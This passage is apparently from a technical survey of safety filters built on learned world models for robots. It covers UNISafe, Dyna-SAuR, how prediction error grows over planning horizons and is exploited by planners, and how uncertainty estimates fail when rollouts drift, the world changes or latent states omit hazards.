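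2. Sort these 30 levels from smallest to largest.
3. Use the one at position 31 × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 28th.

If a new recording comes from the same source as these 30, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps will stay below the threshold. A run of 100 ordinary steps could therefore still produce ten false alarms, and up to one run in ten could produce more. A stricter version would use each recording's highest uncertainty, so that no step could exceed the threshold. Seo and colleagues rejected it because the ensemble's estimates are noisy, and a few high values would raise the threshold so far that it missed unfamiliar transitions.

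As with the basic method, the guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not the number of unfamiliar transitions the filter misses. An ensemble that assigned zero uncertainty to every transition would satisfy the guarantee without ever detecting an unfamiliar one. The calibration can't measure the detection rate because the held-out data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

The threshold still matters a lot. In the test with 1,000 safe drives, the calibrated threshold produced a value function that correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced the figure for safe states to 85%.

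### UNISafe in simulation

Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with LatentSafe on a car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The data consisted of 1,000 drives that avoided every state where a crash was unavoidable, and 50 random drives. LatentSafe classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified only 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, UNISafe's fallback policy stayed safe in 82% of runs and LatentSafe's in 63%. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starting states, most of which were easier, the two were almost equal, at 97% and 98%.

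With 500 random drives instead of 50, both methods classified states equally well. This fits the purpose of the uncertainty term, which is to make up for missing examples of failure.

The car test also needed information that wasn't in the images. Driving off the edge of the map was safe but unfamiliar, so UNISafe would have treated it as a failure. To prevent this, the experimenters used the car's true position to turn off the uncertainty penalty there. A robot in the real world wouldn't have this information, so it would have to avoid harmless unfamiliar places as well as dangerous ones.

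In the main simulated test, block plucking, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of safe and unsafe attempts, and each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions. The last three rows of the table are variants of UNISafe that use other measures of uncertainty.

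| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Predicted noise only | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Similarity to the data | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy and had the highest success rate. But it intervened about five times as often as LatentSafe and left more runs unfinished.

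Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe achieved the lowest failure rate, but the total-uncertainty variant, which doesn't separate noise from lack of knowledge, failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs. It also left 28% of runs unfinished. Among runs that ended in success or failure, the variant failed in 25% and standard UNISafe in 22%. The variant's lower failure rate therefore seems to come from stalling more often rather than handling the blocks better. Which version is better depends on how much worse a fallen block is than an unfinished job.

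They also varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, and tried a second task policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. The table gives the failure rates, and its last column gives the share of UNISafe runs that were unfinished.

| Task policy and blocks | No filter | LatentSafe | UNISafe | Unfinished with UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
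| Imitation, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Reward-trained, varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, LatentSafe was worse than no filter. The world model's data came from the reward-trained policy, so the imitation policy may have led the arm into situations where LatentSafe's value function was too optimistic. UNISafe reduced failures in all four cases, by about two-thirds at most.

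Another experiment compared the filter with an uncertainty penalty of the kind planners use. A policy trained with this penalty inside a world model failed in 63% of runs with standard blocks and 95% with varied ones. Adding UNISafe cut these rates to 26% and 36%, though it left 33% and 23% of runs unfinished. The experiment tested only one penalty weight, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

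### UNISafe on a real arm

The hardware test used Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower and place them on top without making it collapse. The training data consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down, with a filter checking every action. The tower still collapsed in 41 of the 50 replays with LatentSafe but only 4 with UNISafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter value threshold in this test to compensate for its inflated safety estimates.

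A replayed sequence doesn't adapt when the filter changes an action, so this test measures how well the filter prevents a collapse, but not whether the arm could still finish the task. The blocks also started in nearly the same arrangement every time. Within those limits, the test is strong evidence that treating uncertain transitions as failures can help a real robot with a task that is very hard to model by hand.

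UNISafe has no guarantee for the filter as a whole. Errors in the world model, the failure classifier or the learned value function can let a dangerous action through. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

### Letting the certain set grow

UNISafe and LatentSafe both learn from a fixed dataset, so an action that is unfamiliar on the first day stays forbidden until someone collects more data and retrains the filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* presents a method, Dyna-SAuR, that repeats this cycle automatically. It works with measured states such as positions and speeds, so it needs an ordinary learned dynamics model and no image encoder. Each round has three stages:

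1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on all the data so far.
2. Train a safety filter in rollouts of the ensemble, to avoid both the failure set and every state-action pair outside the certain set.
3. Train the task policy under this filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment, and add the new real data to the dataset.

The certain set uses Infoprop's limit on the entropy of a single step. Leaving the set counts as a failure during filter training, whereas a rollout that exceeds Infoprop's second limit, on accumulated uncertainty, ends without a penalty. Better data enlarge the certain set, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

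The filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary, allows those on one side, and replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one. In a task where the action a is a force between −1 and 1, the filter policy outputs a number g, also between −1 and 1. The sign of g determines the direction in which the filter pushes, and its size determines how much the filter forbids. When g is positive, the filter requires a ≥ 2g − 1. If g is 0.75, the force must be at least 0.5, so a proposed force of 0.1 becomes 0.5. If g is close to zero, the filter allows almost every force.

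Dyna-SAuR trains this policy with a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. If the system leaves the safe and certain region, the policy receives −1/(1 − γ) and the rollout ends. With γ = 0.99, the return is 100 if the system never leaves, −100 if it leaves at once, and zero if it leaves after about 69 steps. The value therefore reflects how long the filter can keep the system in that region, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi value gives the smallest margin. A small penalty on the size of g discourages the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

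In the first test, a simulated cart had to reach a target near the end of its track without tipping its pole too far. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. Its certain set initially lay far from the target and expanded until the cart could reach the target.

The second test used Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. The robot must not fall, lean too far or jump too high. If it pushes off too hard, it can't correct the jump in mid-air, so the filter has to act before the robot's feet leave the ground. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than PPO-Lagrangian, Infoprop with no safety mechanism, or a learned filter without an uncertainty check.

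These counts exclude the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for Walker and had no safety constraints. The other methods had the same amount of uncounted experience or the same initial data, so the comparison was fair in this respect. But a real robot taking 50 steps a second would need about 22 hours to take 4 million steps, and its falls during that time would matter too, unless safe recordings already exist.

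A check on the cart's dynamics models supports using the certain set. In two slices of the state space, every state-action pair that the method classified as certain had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The models were accurate over a considerably larger region, so the filter was stricter than necessary.

Caution also limited what the agent learned. Infoprop without a filter earned more reward on both tasks. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian but stopped improving, and its certain set grew less than on the cart task. The paper lists the difficulty of expanding the certain set efficiently in high-dimensional systems as a limitation.

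## How model error grows with the horizon and is exploited by planners

Every trigger and filter described so far relies on predictions several steps ahead, and two effects make these predictions unreliable. The first is that small errors accumulate from step to step, so a prediction fifty steps ahead is usually worse than one five steps ahead. The second is model exploitation, which can get worse as a planner compares more plans.

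### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose a model's distribution for the next state is always within δ of the true one by this measure. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the predicted chance of any event within N steps, such as entering the failure set, is then wrong by at most

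1 − (1 − δ)^N.

To see why, imagine running the model and the real system side by side, with the same random draws wherever possible. At each step they move to the same state with probability at least 1 − δ, so they stay together for all N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^N. One can fail while the other stays safe only if they have reached different states.

| Steps | Largest error in the failure chance, δ = 0.01 | Largest error, δ = 0.001 |
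|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

Suppose a shield allows plans with a risk of up to 5%, and δ is 0.01. If the model predicts a risk of 0.1% over five steps, the true risk is at most about 5%. If it predicts the same risk over fifty steps, the true risk could be almost 40%, so the shield could allow a plan that far exceeds its limit.

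The worst case can happen, for example when a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step and the model predicts that it never will. Over fifty steps, the true chance of a breakdown is 39%, but the model still predicts zero. Most errors do less harm, because many have no effect on safety and some cancel out.

Total variation is too strict a measure for systems with very little noise. If a car will slow to exactly 9.51 m/s and the model predicts exactly 9.50 m/s, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value. For such systems, *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) and similar work instead bound the distance between the predicted and true states, which grows in the same way as the width of a tube. That paper assumes that the one-step error stays below its limit at every state the rollout visits, which is hard to ensure when a planner steers the rollout.

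### When the danger lies beyond the horizon

A short prediction accumulates less error but leaves out whatever happens after it ends. In the braking example, a planner with a one-second horizon classified the car as safe when the car could no longer stop before the wet patch.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much a short planning horizon hurts performance on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the arm and objects closest to a target. With a perfect simulator, it succeeded in 92% of runs when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of runs at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped. The planner failed partly because an arm sometimes has to move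 away from its target first, for example to position the gripper, and a five-step plan that does this gets a poor score.

With the same amount of computation, a thirty-step horizon raised the learned model's success rate from 30% to 47%, despite the extra prediction error. These tasks had distant goals rather than distant hazards, but short horizons miss hazards too, since a five-step prediction can't include a collision at step twelve.

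### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's score for each one has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the most favourable error, so the chosen plan's score is too high by about 3.2σ on average. The average error is about 1.5σ for 10 plans, 2.5σ for 100 and 3.9σ for 10,000. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

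The effect can make a planner judge a plan safe when none of the plans is. Suppose each of the 1,000 plans would carry a car 0.5 m too far, and the predicted stopping point has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Any one plan has a 0.6% chance of looking safe, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 looks safe is 99.8%.

In practice, similar plans have similar errors, so 1,000 candidates have fewer than 1,000 independent errors. An error that all the plans share doesn't affect which one the planner chooses. However, CEM samples around its previous best candidates, so the search moves towards any error it has found that makes a plan look better than it is.

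The harm from exploited model errors depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between plans. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) proves that, for a fixed set of N plans whose errors are unrelated to their real costs, the chosen plan is on average at most 2σ√(2 log N) worse than the best one. If σ, the scale of the errors, is small, the planner still chooses well, and searching more can help.

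### What longer searches do in practice

Jia and colleagues looked for both situations in simulation. For each failed plan, they checked whether the model gave a known solution a better score than every plan the planner had tried. If so, the planner had not found a good enough plan. Otherwise, the model had given a bad plan too good a score.

On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, 29 of 34 failures with the world model DINO-WM came from too little search. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures came from bad scores. The scoring rule worked well there when Jia and colleagues applied it to the real outcomes, separating successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy was only 0.54 when they applied it to the predicted outcomes.

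Making the search four times larger raised DINO-WM's successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Meta-World, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, Meta-World successes rose from 27 to 34, a difference small enough to be chance.

Tian and colleagues executed the planner's best plan after every round of a single search. On Wall, the door task described earlier, the plan solved 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so the planner was mostly selecting for model error.

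*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) reports tests of thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. In one block-pushing example, increasing the planner's updates from four to twelve at a single decision improved the predicted score but made the task fail.

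An anticipatory trigger that checks only the predicted outcome can miss these failures. On Wall, the predicted cost was no better than chance at separating plans that had gone wrong from those that still worked (0.51 on the same scale).

### Why filters suffer less

A safety filter usually checks one action that another controller proposed. If that controller did not search the filter's model for favourable errors, an unsafe proposal is not especially likely to look safe. In the car example, a single unsafe plan has a 0.6% chance of passing the check, but a planner that can choose among 1,000 unsafe plans has a 99.8% chance of finding one that passes.

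Model-predictive shielding keeps this advantage because it simulates only one backup policy. A predictive safety filter has to search over continuations of the proposed action, and it accepts the action if any of them looks safe. If it tries 1,000 continuations of an unsafe action and their errors are independent, the 99.8% figure applies again. A fallback policy trained to maximise predicted safety has the same weakness, as in the example of the car and the grey circle.

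The filter's first action still stays as close as possible to the proposal, which often keeps it near familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) applies this idea to a planner that corrects a robot's normal policy. The planner samples candidates around the action the policy proposes, which reduces but does not eliminate exploitation of the world model. Alrasheed and colleagues used a world model to choose among only eight action sequences from a policy trained on demonstrations, and the success rate rose from 65% to 77%. On a subset of the tasks, using more than sixteen candidates brought no further improvement.

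A learning agent can reduce the filter's advantage. If the agent earns more reward in places that the filter wrongly allows, it will learn to propose actions that lead there. The search for model errors then happens during training instead of inside the filter.

### Models that rank policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy earns more reward than another in reality but less in the model. Suppose a robot really earns 9 by taking a detour and 8 by taking a shortcut, but the model predicts 9 for the detour and 10 for the shortcut. An agent that relies on the model will switch to the shortcut, even though it earns less in reality.

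The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the agent can make any small change to at least one of its policies. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy earns the same in reality or in the model. The proof treats a policy as a list of action probabilities that can change slightly:

1. Each small change to the probabilities raises or lowers the expected reward, both in reality and in the model.
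2. If some change raises the reward in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair.
3. No such change exists only if the two rewards always increase fastest in the same direction.
4. The expected reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. This makes it so regular that, if the directions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere, and the model must rank all policies correctly.

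There is no reason to expect a model fitted to limited data to meet this last condition exactly. Considering only good policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and it covers policies that are almost deterministic. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, exploitation is sometimes avoidable, but the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees this.

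Many of these wrong rankings involve tiny differences in reward. The paper therefore also defines ε-exploitation, in which reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Its effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ). Disagreements larger than ε are impossible if h is no greater than the safe horizon

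H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

where δ is again the largest one-step error in total variation. For ε = 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. With δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, a hundred times less error for roughly ten times the horizon.

The formula comes from the simulation lemma, which limits how much a policy's total reward can differ between two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original limit was so loose that it became meaningless at long horizons. Their version gives the smallest limit that always holds,

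B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

B is the discounted sum of the failure-probability bound over time, or the sum of γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] over all steps t. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. Suppose the model's estimate of each policy's reward is off by at most 1. If the model ranks the worse of two policies higher, the predicted reward gap and the true gap add up to at most 2, so they can't both be larger than 1.

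A simple example reaches this limit. A machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down. In reality, action A is safe and action B has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown, but the model has the two reversed. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A earns 11 and always choosing B earns 10, while the model predicts the opposite. Most errors are less harmful. In one of the paper's three-state examples, the theorem's bound on the disagreement was 8.79, but the largest actual disagreement was 0.66.

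### What carries over to a shield

The theorem concerns how a model ranks policies by reward in problems with a finite number of states and actions. A shield instead compares predicted risk with a fixed limit, so it can fail even when the model ranks policies correctly. Suppose two policies have true failure risks of 10% and 20%, and the model predicts 1% and 2%. The ranking is correct, but a shield with a 5% limit allows both policies even though their true risks exceed it. If the true risks are 1% and 2% and the model swaps them, the ranking is wrong, but the same shield correctly allows both.

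A shield can therefore be unsafe even within the safe horizon. With δ = 0.01 and 11 steps, the predicted chance of failure can be wrong by more than 10 percentage points. A shield's designer needs the failure-probability bound, which also holds for continuous states. Wrong rankings do matter, however, when a shield chooses the fallback policy with the lowest predicted risk.

### Accurate predictions and poor control

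The error bounds use the model's worst one-step error, while a standard accuracy test reports an average. Suppose two models predict a car's speed for 1,000 test transitions, ten of them on wet road. Model A is off by 0.01 m/s every time, while model B is off by 0.005 m/s on dry road and 0.3 m/s on wet road. B has the lower average error, about 0.008 m/s, but it is much worse at predicting whether the car will stop on a wet patch.

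*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, cites a 2020 study by Lambert and colleagues, which found that a model's one-step accuracy need not correlate with how well a controller performs when using it. Alrasheed and colleagues saw something similar when they made their predictor 81 times larger. Its predictions improved, but the distance over which it could guide a five-step planner did not.

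Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the Wall task to a mismatch in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates and its error on test data was normal, so ordinary testing missed the problem. After the team corrected the positions and trained the model further, the planner's success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

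A wrong prediction is only one way for a model-based system to fail. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists six stages where errors can enter:

- the data and current observations
- the estimate of the present state, including memory
- the predicted dynamics
- the scoring and choice of plans
- the execution of the chosen action
- the feedback that updates the model

Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If a robot crashes during a manoeuvre missing from its data, the fault lies in the data, even though the bad prediction and bad plan came later. If the model predicted the crash but the scoring rule ignored it, a more accurate model would not have helped. They suggest testing whether an error changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans count as acceptable. In the two-car-model example, this would reveal B's weakness if the test included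 braking on a wet road.

### Ways to limit the damage

Short rollouts reduce accumulated error but leave later dangers unchecked, unless the plan must end in a terminal set. During training, agents usually use an estimate of future reward in place of the steps after a short rollout ends. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that this estimate can be far too high at states where rollouts stop, because the agent never trains on what happens next. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the estimate is weighted at 95% after 5 steps and 37% after 100. The paper therefore uses long rollouts and stops them when uncertainty is too high, much as Infoprop does.

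Alrasheed and colleagues tested how much replanning from fresh measurements helps, compared with planning that used only the first observation and then the model's own predictions.

| Horizon | Success without new observations | Success with replanning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

Replanning helped more when the planner could look far enough ahead to reach the goal. With the short horizon, the planner still evaluated plans for reaching a distant goal from a five-step prediction, even after a fresh measurement. Giving the planner intermediate targets five steps apart, taken from an expert's solution, raised success with the short horizon from 30% to 76%.

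On the Wall task, the standard procedure replans and stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans get worse. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised this to 88%. But replanning helps only if the first plan did no lasting damage, such as knocking over a tower. Each new search also uses the same model, so it can select the same favourable error again.

Feedback control can keep deviations from the planned path small, as in the corridor example. But if the model is wrong about where the danger is, the plan itself can lead to the wrong place, and feedback control can't correct that.

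Another remedy is to rely less on the model to choose actions. On 168 new Meta-World tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded demonstrations whose starting and final hand positions best matched each task. When they used the world model to choose one of the 30, the arm succeeded in at most 87 tasks. When they ignored the model and averaged the 30 action sequences, it succeeded in 127. Averaging also outperformed a search that started from the demonstrations, mostly because it placed the hand more accurately. But on Wall, averaging solved only 3 of 64 problems, because the demonstrations went through the door at different times.

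A certainty constraint, like the one in UPSi, reduces both effects by keeping plans where the model is accurate. If it reduces the largest one-step error from 0.01 to 0.001, the system can look 50 steps ahead instead of 5 with the same 4.9% error in the predicted chance of failure. It also excludes many of the plans with large errors that a planner could exploit. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists uncertainty-aware planning as a useful remedy for accumulating errors, but concludes that no remedy eliminates them. The constraint also lets the planner exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate, because a search for plans that look both safe and certain will favour places where that estimate is too low.

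## When the model is wrong and its uncertainty is low

An uncertainty limit protects a machine only if the uncertainty estimate rises wherever the model is wrong. If the estimate stays low, the planner relies on a false prediction and the anticipatory trigger doesn't fire. This can happen because a world model's rollouts drift back to states similar to those in its training data, because the world has changed since training, or because the latent state leaves out something that matters for safety.

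### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Many image-based agents, including those in the Dreamer family, use a recurrent state space model (RSSM), a world model whose latent state combines a random part with a memory of earlier steps. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement reveals when an RSSM's long rollouts go wrong. The tests used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker forward.

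They trained an RSSM five times on each task, each time with five extra networks that predict the next latent state. From every training run, they chose the ten starting states where these networks disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. From each state, they ran the model 50 steps ahead ten times. To find the true error, they executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

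The position error grew steadily in rollouts from familiar starting states, while disagreement stayed low. Disagreement was high at first in rollouts from unfamiliar states, but it soon fell to the same level even though the error kept accumulating. By the end of a rollout, disagreement no longer distinguished unfamiliar starts from familiar ones.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's transitions pull the latent state towards regions that its training data cover well. Suppose a world model was trained only on cars driving at about 10 m/s, and a rollout starts at 14 m/s. The model might predict speeds of 12, 11, 10.5 and 10.25 m/s over the next four seconds, while the real car continues at 14. The networks' predictions differ at the first step because 14 m/s is outside the training data. By the fourth step their predictions are similar, because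 the training data include plenty of examples near 10 m/s, but the predicted position is more than 12 m behind the real one. The same kind of error occurred in a single step when the simulated car jumped out of the purple rectangle in the UNISafe experiments.

In contrast, the predictions of an ordinary ensemble that works with measured positions and speeds became unstable from an unfamiliar state. Its disagreement stayed high, so the failure was at least visible.

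The RSSMs also overestimated rewards in long rollouts, though their predictions were accurate when each step started from a fresh image. A trained agent's data mostly show it performing well, so a rollout that drifts towards those data also drifts towards high rewards. A safety filter could overestimate safety in the same way if most of its data show safe behaviour.

The evidence for the attractor is partly qualitative. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent space for the best training run on each task, and Berger and colleagues say the observation needs further study. They tested only RSSMs and one close variant. Their choice of starting states may also exaggerate the fall in disagreement, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be followed by lower ones. This effect can't explain the familiar rollouts, where the error grew without any rise in disagreement.

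A filter that checks every predicted step can still catch the high disagreement at the start of a rollout from an unfamiliar state, and Infoprop's running total would include it, but a filter that checks only the end of the plan would miss it. In the rollouts from familiar states, no step had clearly high disagreement.

World models can also lose a hazard during a rollout. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A probe could read an obstacle from latent states based on camera images, but its accuracy decayed as the model predicted further ahead. Ensemble disagreement was no better than chance at indicating the obstacle (0.52, where 0.5 is chance). The car avoided obstacles only when the planner received their true coordinates.

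### Other warning signs inside a world model

Disagreement isn't the only signal available while a model is running. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but don't match reality. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on videos of 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals, none of which needs labels or further training:

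- **Round-trip error.** Turn the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the latent state has changed.
- **Instability.** The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several small steps. Measure how much its estimate of the final result moves between the later steps.
- **Variation between seeds.** Repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure the spread.

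Fast motion raises all three signals even when the model is accurate, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of change in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, the rank correlation between each signal and the quality of the predicted video had an absolute value of about 0.80. They measured quality relative to a baseline that repeats the last frame.

The apparent conflict with *Biased Dreams* may arise because the two studies tested different things. Hansen and Wang tested, across 200 very different tasks, whether a signal can identify the sequences that a model predicts badly. Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement keeps rising as the error grows within one rollout. A signal could do well on the first test and badly on the second. For example, the round-trip check would probably pass a rollout that had drifted to a familiar but wrong scene, because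 the model can draw and re-encode that scene without difficulty. Video quality is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a small obstacle covers few pixels.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of missing data, and they used the round-trip error to decide what to collect. On ten new tasks, a planner using the original model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for random actions. Retraining the model on 50 recordings per task, gathered where the round-trip error was highest, raised the score to 0.33. Recordings by expert policies or human players raised it to 0.36. All the tasks were simulated, and the scores average only three attempts per task.

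*MEND* (2026) also detects hallucination without labels. It finds suspicious patches of a predicted scene, then either moves them towards more plausible values or saves the prediction for retraining. The more plausible values are not necessarily more accurate.

### A world that has changed since training

A model that is accurate when training ends can become wrong later if the brakes wear or the floor becomes slippery. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated such a change with a car that can steer but not brake. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times faster than in training.

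UNISafe, the filter that treats uncertain transitions as failures, did not prevent a crash. When the car entered the zone, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and it stayed below the calibrated threshold until the collision. A map of disagreement across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

Disagreement between the networks depends only on their inputs. If the latent state and the action look the same as in training, the networks make the same predictions as before, however much the world has changed. More training data from the old conditions would make their predictions agree even more closely.

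Suppose a car travels at 1 m/s and can turn at up to 0.5 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 1/0.5 = 2 m. If it drives straight at a long wall, it must start turning at least 2 m away, and its safety value is d − 2, where d is the distance to the wall. If its speed rises to 1.5 m/s, the radius becomes 3 m and the true value is d − 3. A filter that still uses d − 2 will overestimate the margin by a metre everywhere and start the turn a metre too late.

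### Safety information missing from the latent state

Sometimes the sensors don't detect the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter trained with both an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted it in time in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 85% of trials.

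In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera-only world model recognised spilled rice easily but often failed to predict spills, giving a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

An engineer can check for missing information before deployment. Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label Y an observation X removes:

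I(Y; X)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. A value of 0 means that the observation reveals nothing about safety, and 1 means that it settles the question. For the wax, the ordinary camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80. Plain accuracy would have hidden most of this gap, at 87% and 97%. If 90% of images are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate and useless.

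#### When the encoder drops a visible hazard

A hazard that is visible in the image can be missing from the latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a randomly placed block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The world model's encoder gave both scenes in a pair almost the same latent state. The encoder was trained to predict the next latent state, which it could do without retaining information about the block.

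One experiment compared a filter on this latent state with two alternatives. The first added safety labels to the world model's training, and the second used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. All three were calibrated to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

| Latent state used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Accepted dangers caused by the block | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
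|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The filter on the original latent state met its 2% target on average, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Most dangers in the maze came from the walls, which the filter could detect from the ball's position and speed, so its failure to detect the block had little effect on the average. With the filter that used the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but 6% of runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters. The comparison covers one maze and one world model.

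In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues also found that a world model's raw latent states were a poor guide to safety. When they used distances between these states to classify a simulated car's positions as safe or unsafe, the balanced accuracy was 76%. Adding a small network trained on the car's true positions raised this to 94%.

#### A failure that no monitor can detect

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that a world model can predict its latent states perfectly while the machine becomes arbitrarily unsafe. In one example, a cart carries a pole, and the encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so the model can predict it without them.

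In two simulated runs, the pole started at the same angle. In one run the cart started at rest in the middle of the track, and in the other it started 1.5 m from the middle, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds. The latent states, actions and prediction errors were identical throughout, so no monitor that uses only the latent states and actions can distinguish the runs.

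Missing information does less harm if its effect on safety is limited. Let φ(z) be the margin that the filter calculates from latent state z, and let D(z) be the most that the true margin can drop among the reachable states that share this z. If φ is correct for a chosen reference state in each group, the true margin is at least

φ(z) − D(z).

If the encoder blurs the cart's position by at most 0.3 m, the filter can subtract 0.3 m from its margin and stay safe. No margin is large enough if the cart could be anywhere, because D is then unlimited.

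Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders that took the cart's true state as input instead of images. They trained 30 normally and 30 with an extra requirement that the cart's position be readable from the latent state. The requirement cut the median estimate of D from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where the margin is at most 1. The model's prediction error was slightly higher on average with the requirement, so a standard accuracy test would not have favoured the safer encoders.

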